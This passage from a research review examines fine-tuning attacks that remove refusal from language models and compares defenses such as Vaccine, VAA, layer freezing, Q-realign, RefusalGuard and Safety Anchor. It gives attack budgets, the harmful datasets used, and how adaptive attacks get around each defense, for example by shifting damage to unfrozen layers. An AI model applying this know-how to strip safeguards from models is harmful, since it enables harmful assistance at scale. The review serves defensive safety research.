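To find out how long the defenses last, Zloczower and colleagues applied all six to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then attacked each defended model, and each original, with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Each attack made three passes over the data, or 3,375 updates. They repeated the attack at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the originals.

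They measured each model at 21 checkpoints. A judge called StrongREJECT rated from 0 to 1 how useful the model's answers were for 1,000 unseen harmful requests. They measured capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372. Most of the defended models became harmful during the first pass, over the same range of training as the undefended ones. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

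Ending above the release level is a low bar for failure, though, since a rise of 0.022 hardly matters to anyone. The individual runs differ a great deal, as these four at the highest learning rate show:

| Run | Final harmfulness | Capability at release | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
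| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

On Llama-2, Vaccine produced the worst outcome for a defender, an attacked model that was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP should have made Zephyr collapse, but the attacked model kept most of its capability. VAA is an anchoring defense, but on Qwen3 it behaved more like a self-destruction defense. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then declined, while capability dropped to about chance level.

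VAA on Zephyr is the one clear case of lasting resistance. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. But the defense would make the model worse for ordinary users, since VAA had lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Useful answers score higher on StrongREJECT, so part of the low score may reflect a model too damaged to write them. The same defense failed on Llama-3.1, so its success on Zephyr depends on something about that model or how VAA happened to train on it.

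Each run used a single random seed and repeated the data in the same order on every pass. This matters more for VAA's success on Zephyr than for the failures. Given Qi and colleagues' attacks on RepNoise with shuffled data, surviving one run is weak evidence, and VAA would need to withstand many data orders. Zloczower and colleagues also note that an even longer attack might break it.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about RepNoise, which was not among the six defenses tested, although earlier work had already found that larger attacks defeat it. The researchers tested an adapted version of SAM-unlearning, replacing its original target, hazardous biology, with harmful BeaverTails answers.

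### What the curves say about geometry

The six defenses intervene in different places. Vaccine perturbs activations, VAA and SAM-unlearning perturb weights, Booster and CTRAP simulate a gradient step, and SDD changes only the answers in the training data. Most of them eroded under the same attack, which suggests that the attack budget matters more than where a defense intervenes. For the separability account, this means that training a model to tolerate shifted activations gave Vaccine no obvious lasting advantage.

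This similarity is weaker evidence against a role for geometry than it appears. Only Vaccine intervenes on activations directly, but all six defenses change activations by changing the weights. The six may have left harmful and harmless prompts in much the same arrangement, or the attack may have destroyed different arrangements equally fast. Zloczower and colleagues did not measure activations during training, so their curves fit either explanation.

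All seven Llama-3.1 models may have reached the highest score that this training data can produce, so their matching endpoints don't show that the defenses failed equally fast, either. A better test of the causal claim would compare how many updates each model needs to reach a fixed level of harmfulness, such as 0.25. The early part of the curves could still mislead, because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 updates. By update 33, the model had received the equivalent of fewer than two updates at the full rate. A flat start therefore counts as resistance only if the undefended model had already become harmful by the same point.

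The original Vaccine paper comes closer to providing the missing measurement. Huang and colleagues tracked drift during fine-tuning. In the model with ordinary safety training, drift began to climb at around step 1,000, and the loss on safe answers rose noticeably after about step 1,500. The Vaccine model drifted less and kept a lower loss. This order would be expected if drift causes the failure, but drift measures only distance and can be large while separability stays the same. They also measured drift only on safety data, so the paper has no comparison with harmless prompts.

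To learn whether geometry fails before refusal, researchers would need to choose a layer and token in advance and fit a linear probe to the released model. At every checkpoint, they would run the same harmful and harmless prompts and record four things:

- the share of harmful prompts that the original probe still catches at its original threshold;
- the AUROC of a new probe fitted at that checkpoint;
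- the drift on both kinds of prompts;
- the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses.

If the new probe's AUROC fell before refusal did, the model would have lost separability first. If only the original probe began to miss harmful prompts, the activations would have moved but remained separable. If refusal failed while both probes still worked, the geometry they measure would not be enough to maintain refusal. Vaccine's training covers shifts up to size $\rho$, so its refusal should hold while the drift stays below $\rho$ and become unreliable beyond it.

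Taking the same measurements on an undefended model, and on a defended model trained for equally long on harmless data, would show which changes are specific to losing refusal. The experiment would also need to be run with the training data in several different orders and with checkpoints closer together. In the existing experiment, each later checkpoint comes after about 1.5 times as many updates as the one before, so two failures that happened at different times between updates 718 and 1,057 would appear simultaneous.

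Zloczower and colleagues have already done most of the computation for such a study. They ran 1,000 harmful prompts through each of 2,016 checkpoints, including some from four additional undefended models. Saving the activations and adding a set of harmless prompts would have taken little more computation. Other researchers would have to retrain the models, because the team is releasing its code but not the defended or attacked weights.

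## What stays separable after refusal is lost, and whether protecting it helps

Lee and colleagues ran part of the experiment that is missing for Vaccine and the other five defenses. They fitted a probe to each of six chat models with no special defense, attacked the models with 100 harmful examples, and applied the original probes to the attacked versions. The results show how much of the geometry is left once refusal is gone, but they can't show whether geometry or refusal fails first because the measurements cover only the end of the attack.

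### A probe from before the attack

The researchers used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. They took the last token's activation at four depths, between 30% and 75% of the way through each model, and attacked each model three times. Although the attacked models refused 6% of harmful requests or less, the old probe still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones:

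| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts only, no language model | 0.834 to 0.846 |
| New probe on three base models without safety training | 0.907 to 0.944 |
| New probe on the chat models built from them | 0.946 to 0.976 |
| Old probe on the six attacked models | 0.750 to 0.995 |

The comparison with base models makes this result less surprising. Training after the base stage added only 0.026 to 0.043 to the AUROC, so most of the separation comes from pretraining, and there is little reason to expect a short attack to erase it. Base models show this separation without having been trained to refuse, so separation alone is not enough to produce refusal.

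The last row also overstates the probe's performance, because Lee and colleagues tested it on the same prompts they had fitted it to. On new prompts, the old probe's AUROC on attacked Llama-3.1-8B models ranged from 0.824, barely above the 0.813 for word counts, to 0.942.

The probe's threshold held up much worse than its ranking. In 49 of the 72 measurements, the probe classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy was lower the further the scores had moved (rank correlation −0.80), as in the invented example with a stationary threshold. In one layer of Tulu-3-8B, on a test set with two harmful prompts for every harmless one, accuracy was 33%. Labeling every prompt harmless would also give 33%, so the scores had probably fallen below the threshold.

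Lee and colleagues then set a new threshold using only harmless prompts, so that about 5% of them would trigger a false alarm. On new prompts, this raised the average accuracy on Llama from 60% to 71%, weighting harmful and harmless prompts equally. The shift in scores therefore explains only some of the probe's errors. Moving the threshold also changes only the probe, so the attacked model still complies with harmful prompts.

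### Why Q-realign finds less separation

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Q-realign* that fine-tuning substantially reduces separability. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca instructions, with or without harmful examples mixed in. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together in most layers, and more so when the data contained more harmful examples. With 5% harmful data, the model gave harmful answers to 40% of harmful prompts.

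The two studies differ in almost every part of the measurement:

| | Lee and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | AUROC of a linear probe | Distance between group centers, relative to spread |
| Activation | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Layers | Four depths | Every layer |
| Prompts | Both groups from PKU-SafeRLHF | Alpaca and BeaverTails, at least for the probes |
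| Fine-tuning data | 100 harmful examples | Alpaca, with up to 20% harmful examples |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 10 |

The choice of measure alone could produce the disagreement. For each layer, Tan and colleagues calculate

$$S = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}}\|}{\text{average distance of an activation from its group's center}}.$$

The denominator of $S$ includes spread in every direction, while a probe can ignore uninformative directions. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the centers lie 3 apart along one of them. A typical activation is then about √100 = 10 away from its center, so $S$ is about 0.3. If fine-tuning doubles the standard deviation in the other 99 dimensions, the typical distance becomes about 20 and $S$ drops to 0.15. A probe that uses only the informative dimension has an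 AUROC of 0.98 in both cases.

Something like this seems to have happened in Tan and colleagues' models, since their plots show the harmful activations spreading out after fine-tuning. But the plots also show the centers moving closer, so spreading is only part of the explanation. The training data may partly explain why the centers moved. A model that has learned to answer thousands of everyday instructions may process all requests more alike, whereas Lee and colleagues trained only on harmful requests. However, harmfulness remained linearly decodable in Cao and colleagues' benign fine-tunes, many of which used Alpaca. This suggests that the choice of measure matters more than the training data.

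The choice of prompts also affects the result. Lee and colleagues drew both groups from one dataset because word counts alone distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. A probe that compares Alpaca with BeaverTails may likewise detect differences in style unrelated to harm. Computing both measures on the same fine-tuned models would settle most of this and take little compute.

Tan and colleagues also report a second measure, which they call semantic separability. They generate text directly from the activations at each layer and count how often it contains a refusal. In the original model, nearly all harmful prompts led to refusals from about layer 20 onward. After training with more harmful data, the rate was below 20% even at layer 30. This shows how early in the model the signal to refuse appears, but it measures refusal, not separation. A model that had stopped refusing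 would score low on it however well it distinguished the prompts. (The keyword list that detects refusals also contains "creativity" and "awesome coffee".)

### Moving activations back across the boundary

Tan and colleagues use their diagnosis to repair models that have already lost refusal. Before deployment, companies often *quantize* a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Q-realign adjusts the settings of this compression, such as how to scale each channel, so that it also restores safety. For harmless prompts, the adjustment keeps each layer's output close to what it was. For a harmful prompt with activation $\mathbf{h}$, it minimizes

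$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b)}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ belong to a probe fitted to the original chat model. The loss falls as the prompt's score rises, so it pushes harmful activations to the harmful side of the old boundary.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, the repair reduced harmful answers from 40% to 8% when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and from 51% to 11% when 20% was. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than about a percentage point. On Gemma-2-9B with 10% harmful data, harmful answers fell from 67% to 4%. The effect grew with the share of harmful prompts used in the adjustment. On Llama, 16% of answers were still harmful when half the prompts were harmful, and 9% when three quarters were, but the model became incoherent when all of them were.

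Q-realign's result supports the causal claim, because changing the activations restored refusal. The researchers interpret this as a recovery of separability, and their measure $S$ rose. However, the loss doesn't compare harmful activations with harmless ones. It rewards a high score on a fixed probe, which measures the position that Lee and colleagues found had shifted. Q-realign may therefore work by moving harmful prompts back to where the later layers trigger refusal, and the wider gap between harmful and harmless activations may be a side effect.

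Changing a model's score on a fixed probe does not always change its behavior, though. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 workshop paper, used probes as a training signal for models that had their refusal ablated or had never learned to refuse, with a penalty that kept their outputs close to those of the original models. With a fixed probe, the models still produced mostly harmful text. They had learned to shift their activations across the probe's boundary, while harmfulness remained linearly encoded.

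When the researchers refitted the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially. The models rarely refused outright and instead read an innocent meaning into the request or changed the subject. A newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

In both studies, training moved activations relative to a fixed boundary, but only Q-realign's models began refusing again. This may be because fine-tuning had left most of their refusal process in place, so restoring its usual input was enough to trigger it. The models in the workshop paper had no working refusal process.

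The findings in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) fit this explanation. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction produced refusals without changing the model's judgment of whether the request was harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harmfulness representation. A probe trained on harmful and harmless labels can therefore keep working after the refusal signal has disappeared, because it reads harmfulness.

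### Shared directions can still separate prompts

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models, which seems to contradict all the probe results. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets through Llama and Qwen models: math problems, harmful questions from BeaverTails, and hateful statements from ToxiGen. For each dataset, they found the directions that account for most of the size of the activations. They then compared two datasets by their mode subspace overlap,

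$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others in its set. The overlap is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies within the larger one and 0 if the two sets are perpendicular. Harmful and math prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and in some models they overlapped more than the two harmful datasets did with each other.

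A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when their subspaces overlap heavily. Suppose that harmless activations cluster tightly around (10, 1) and harmful ones around (10, −1). The cosine between the two groups' main directions is 99/101, and the overlap is its square, about 0.96. Yet the horizontal axis separates the groups perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues show that harmful prompts do not occupy a subspace of their own, but this does not settle whether a probe can distinguish them from harmless prompts.

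Their results on weights matter more for defenses. Some defenses project a fine-tuning update onto directions associated with safety training, or remove those directions from it, to try to discard the harmful part. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then projected the updates. When they used half of the directions for Qwen-2.5-3B, the model kept a third of its improvement in math and about two fifths of its increase in harmfulness, so the projection did not selectively remove the harmful part.

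Lee and colleagues found a somewhat more specific effect. On Llama, they projected harmful updates onto directions taken from the difference between the base and chat models, and compared this with shrinking the updates by the same amount. After an ordinary attack on all the main weight matrices, projection restored refusal to 88–96%, while shrinking restored it to 48–78%, so the directions carried some safety-relevant information. But for attacks designed to get around a related repair, shrinking worked as well as projection.

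### Where an undamaged activation restores refusal

Lee and colleagues went beyond probing and transplanted activations. They ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same tokens and overwrote the attacked model's activations at one layer with the original's. They did this for the whole prompt and for each new token of the answer.

Refusal returned abruptly as the transplant moved to deeper layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, transplanting the original activations at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of harmful prompts, compared with 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18. The attack had also changed the layers above the transplant, but they could still produce a refusal when they received the original activations.

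Whether the transplanted activations restored refusal depended on their content. Activations from another harmful prompt restored it about half of the time in the middle layers, while those from a harmless prompt restored it at most 10% of the time. This rules out the explanation that activations from any other prompt disrupt the model enough to make it refuse.

In these middle layers, the attacked model's activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, yet the later layers did not refuse. Those later layers did refuse when given the original activations, so refusal must depend on something that the probe does not measure. Adding back the refusal direction on Llama restored refusal to only 37% at the best setting, compared with 92% before the attack. On Qwen2.5-14B, one setting raised refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

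Models also differ in how many directions the missing signal occupies. Transplanting only the main direction of difference between original and attacked activations worked 89% to 100% as well as the full transplant on OLMo-2-13B, but at most 39% as well on Llama and Yi-1.5-9B. A single measure of geometry is unlikely to capture what all of these models lost.

### Freezing the layers

If refusal returns at layer 15, protecting the layers up to that depth might prevent its loss. Lee and colleagues tested this by freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama's 32 layers and repeating the attack on the rest. As a control, they froze the same number of top layers instead. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama refused, which was 92% to 96% before any attack.

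| Training data | No freezing | Layers 0 to 17 frozen | Top layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0% to 5% | 91% to 96% | 16% to 24% |
| 5 harmful, 95 harmless | 0% to 10% | 74% to 92% | 2% to 6% |
| 15 harmful, 85 harmless | 0% to 2% | 8% to 14% | 0% to 2% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0% to 1% | 0% |

Freezing still protected Llama at ten harmful examples but had failed by 25. OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, still refused 95% to 98% of harmful requests after 25 examples with freezing, compared with 10% to 18% without it. With 100 examples, refusal was at most 3% on all six models, each frozen up to its own transition depth. A provider could therefore use freezing to protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but not to stop a customer who deliberately adds more. The frozen Llama model still learned its harmless task.

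Counting refusal phrases slightly overstates the failure, because with freezing, more answers were harmless despite containing no standard refusal. One model, asked to write a program that steals company data, repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". Across the six models, the share of such harmless non-refusals rose from 7% to 30%. However, a safety classifier still rated 89% to 92% of Llama's answers unsafe.

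The transplants show that the attack succeeded by moving the damage to later layers once the defense covered its usual location. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the depth at which original activations restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, well past layer 18, the first one left unfrozen. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left it at layer 15. On four of the six models, training the last layer alone reduced refusal to 13% or less. OLMo-2-13B was the most resistant to this and still refused at least 90%.

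This is a problem for the view that activations up to some depth maintain refusal. The frozen part of an attacked Llama computes exactly the same activations as the original for any prompt. The clusters there stay in the same positions and every measure of separability is unchanged, but the model still complies. A defender would have to protect the layers that use these activations as well as the activations themselves.

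The same problem affected SPPFT, a defense that freezes a band of middle layers. Its developers had tested it with backdoor data and ordinary instructions. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100 harmful examples with the published bands frozen, refusal ended at 0% to 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results.

### Protecting the refusal subspace during training

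Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect a few directions instead of whole layers. They first extract a small refusal subspace from the original model at chosen layers. They then keep all the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its activations. If a module changes an activation from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, and $P$ projects onto the refusal subspace, the training loss is

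$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|P(\tilde{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h})\|^2.$$

The penalty applies only to the part of an edit that lies in the refusal subspace. If the subspace is the horizontal axis and an edit changes an activation by (3, 4), the penalty is 9λ, and the vertical change adds nothing to it.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five models on ten harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests from AdvBench then succeeded 70.5% of the time after ordinary LoRA training and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. The success rate was 23.0% with circuit breakers and 12.0% with RepBend, which pushes safe and unsafe activations apart. Accuracy on grade-school math was lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA, at 67% compared with 76%. The gap was smaller when the training data was harmless math, with accuracy at 79% for RefusalGuard and 81% for LoRA. Attacks then succeeded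 3.5% of the time with RefusalGuard and 36% with LoRA.

Some of the safety figures are hard to reconcile. On Llama, at most 2% of attacks succeeded and at least 98% of answers were refusals, yet between 21% and 33% of answers were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. Refusals should not be rated that high, so the graders may have disagreed or the harmfulness column may measure something else. Until this is resolved, the near-zero success rates deserve some caution.

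The best evidence for the causal claim comes from a comparison that changes only the penalty. Both versions use the same kind of activation edits, and Asif and Amiri tracked how closely activations on harmful prompts aligned with the original refusal subspace:

| Version | Training step | Alignment with refusal subspace | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0.91 | 7% |
| No penalty | 100 | 0.85 | 11% |
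| No penalty | 1,000 | 0.63 | 41% |
| RefusalGuard | 700 | 0.85 | 11% |
| RefusalGuard | 1,000 | 0.84 | 12% |

With the penalty, the model took seven times as many steps to reach an alignment of 0.85, and attack success at that point was the same as without it. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.5, final alignment increased from 0.63 to 0.89 and attack success fell from 41% to 7%, while the score on ordinary tasks declined only from 0.781 to 0.749. Both results are expected if alignment with the subspace maintains refusal.

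The same pattern could arise if the penalty only slowed harmful learning, because a model that has learned less would show both higher alignment and fewer successful attacks. Penalizing a random subspace of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. The tables also don't show how much results varied between runs.

The attack also used few harmful examples. Freezing layers also protected Llama at ten harmful examples but failed by 25. The two experiments used different data and training methods, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a defense that works at ten examples may still fail at 100.

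### Anchoring the last layer

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, argue that constraints inside a model leave too many ways around them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples under three kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What happened to the constrained quantity | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights close to the original | Distance went from 0.90 to 0.88 | Rose from 8% to 73% |
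| Keep activations in all layers close to the original | Distance stayed near 35 | Rose from 12% to 59% |
| Confine each update to one random direction | Eight runs, nearly perpendicular updates | Above 65% in every run |

In the first two tests, harmless training without a constraint moved the model's activations further than harmful training did. The total distance that activations move is therefore of little use for judging safety, contrary to the reasoning behind Vaccine. Movement along particular directions could still matter. An average distance of 35 could include a small movement along the one direction that later layers use to determine whether the model refuses.

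Lu and colleagues instead constrain the final activation $\mathbf{h}$, which the model compares with its output vectors to choose the next token. A provider stores the original model's final activations for a few harmful prompts, called anchors. During a customer's fine-tuning, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x_j) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}(x_j)\|^2$$

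for the $K$ anchors $x_j$. In the main experiments, $K$ was 8 and the training data was 10% harmful. After 20 passes, the protected models gave harmful answers 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.7% without a defense and 62.5% for Vaccine. Average performance on the customers' tasks was unchanged. With 30% harmful data, the rate on Llama was still 7.3%, and the protection also lasted through 50 passes at 10%.

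Even one anchor reduced harmful answers from 68% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that final activations on other harmful prompts lie close to the anchor, at an average squared distance of about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts were movie reviews, which differ from harmful questions in many other ways. A better comparison would use safe questions that sound dangerous. The researchers measured only harmful answers and performance on ordinary tasks, so these questions would also fill a gap by showing whether the anchor makes a model refuse too much.

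The clearest result came from moving the anchor to other layers. With the anchor at layer 2, 77% of answers were harmful, compared with 56% at layer 30 and 6% at layer 32, the last layer. Apparently, the layers above an anchor could learn to comply even though they received nearly the original activations. Lee and colleagues saw the same thing when they froze the lower layers.

This also suggests why RefusalGuard could work even though it constrains internal activations. It keeps the model's weights frozen, so unless the model is edited further, the later layers still respond to the refusal subspace as before. In Lu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, training can change how later layers respond. The causal claim may hold only while the layers that turn activations into refusals stay intact, and most fine-tuning attacks can change those layers.

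Success at the last layer is weaker evidence about geometry. If the output vectors stay fixed, preserving the final activation also preserves the next-token probabilities. For the anchor prompts, the penalty therefore works much like training the model to begin its answer as the original would. Providers can do something similar by mixing refusals into a customer's data, although Qi and colleagues found that this gave only partial protection.

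### Attackers who know the defense

A defense can look strong because nobody has designed an attack for it. Lee and colleagues showed this with a repair that removes the two largest directions of change from an attacked model's weights. After short attacks on four models, the repair restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100%. On Llama, training for eight passes over the harmful data instead of three reduced the rate after repair to about a third. When they designed an attack that spread the change over more directions, the repaired model refused nothing.

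| Defense | Largest attack or longest training in its tests | Result | Attacker who knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer freezing | 100 harmful examples | Refusal at most 3% | Tested, and the defense failed |
| Removing two directions | 100 harmful examples, eight passes | Refusal about 34% | Tested, and the defense failed |
| Q-realign | 20% harmful data, ten passes | 11% harmful answers | No test reported |
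| RefusalGuard | 10 harmful examples | At most 7% of attacks succeeded | No test reported |
| Safety Anchor | 30% harmful data, 20 passes | 7% harmful answers on Llama | No test reported |

An attacker needed to know almost nothing about layer freezing to get around it, because ordinary training used whichever layers remained available. Lu and colleagues tested Safety Anchor against a backdoor attack, in which the model learns to comply only when a prompt contains a trigger. Safety Anchor held harmful answers to 4.7% on prompts with the trigger, but the attack was not designed to defeat the anchor. The penalty acts on the activation just before the answer begins, so a harder test would check whether it also protects the rest of the answer.

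All five defenses require the provider to control the training run or repair the model afterward, so an informed attacker could control only which training examples to submit and how many. RefusalGuard has the most obvious gap, since a customer could easily submit more than ten harmful examples.
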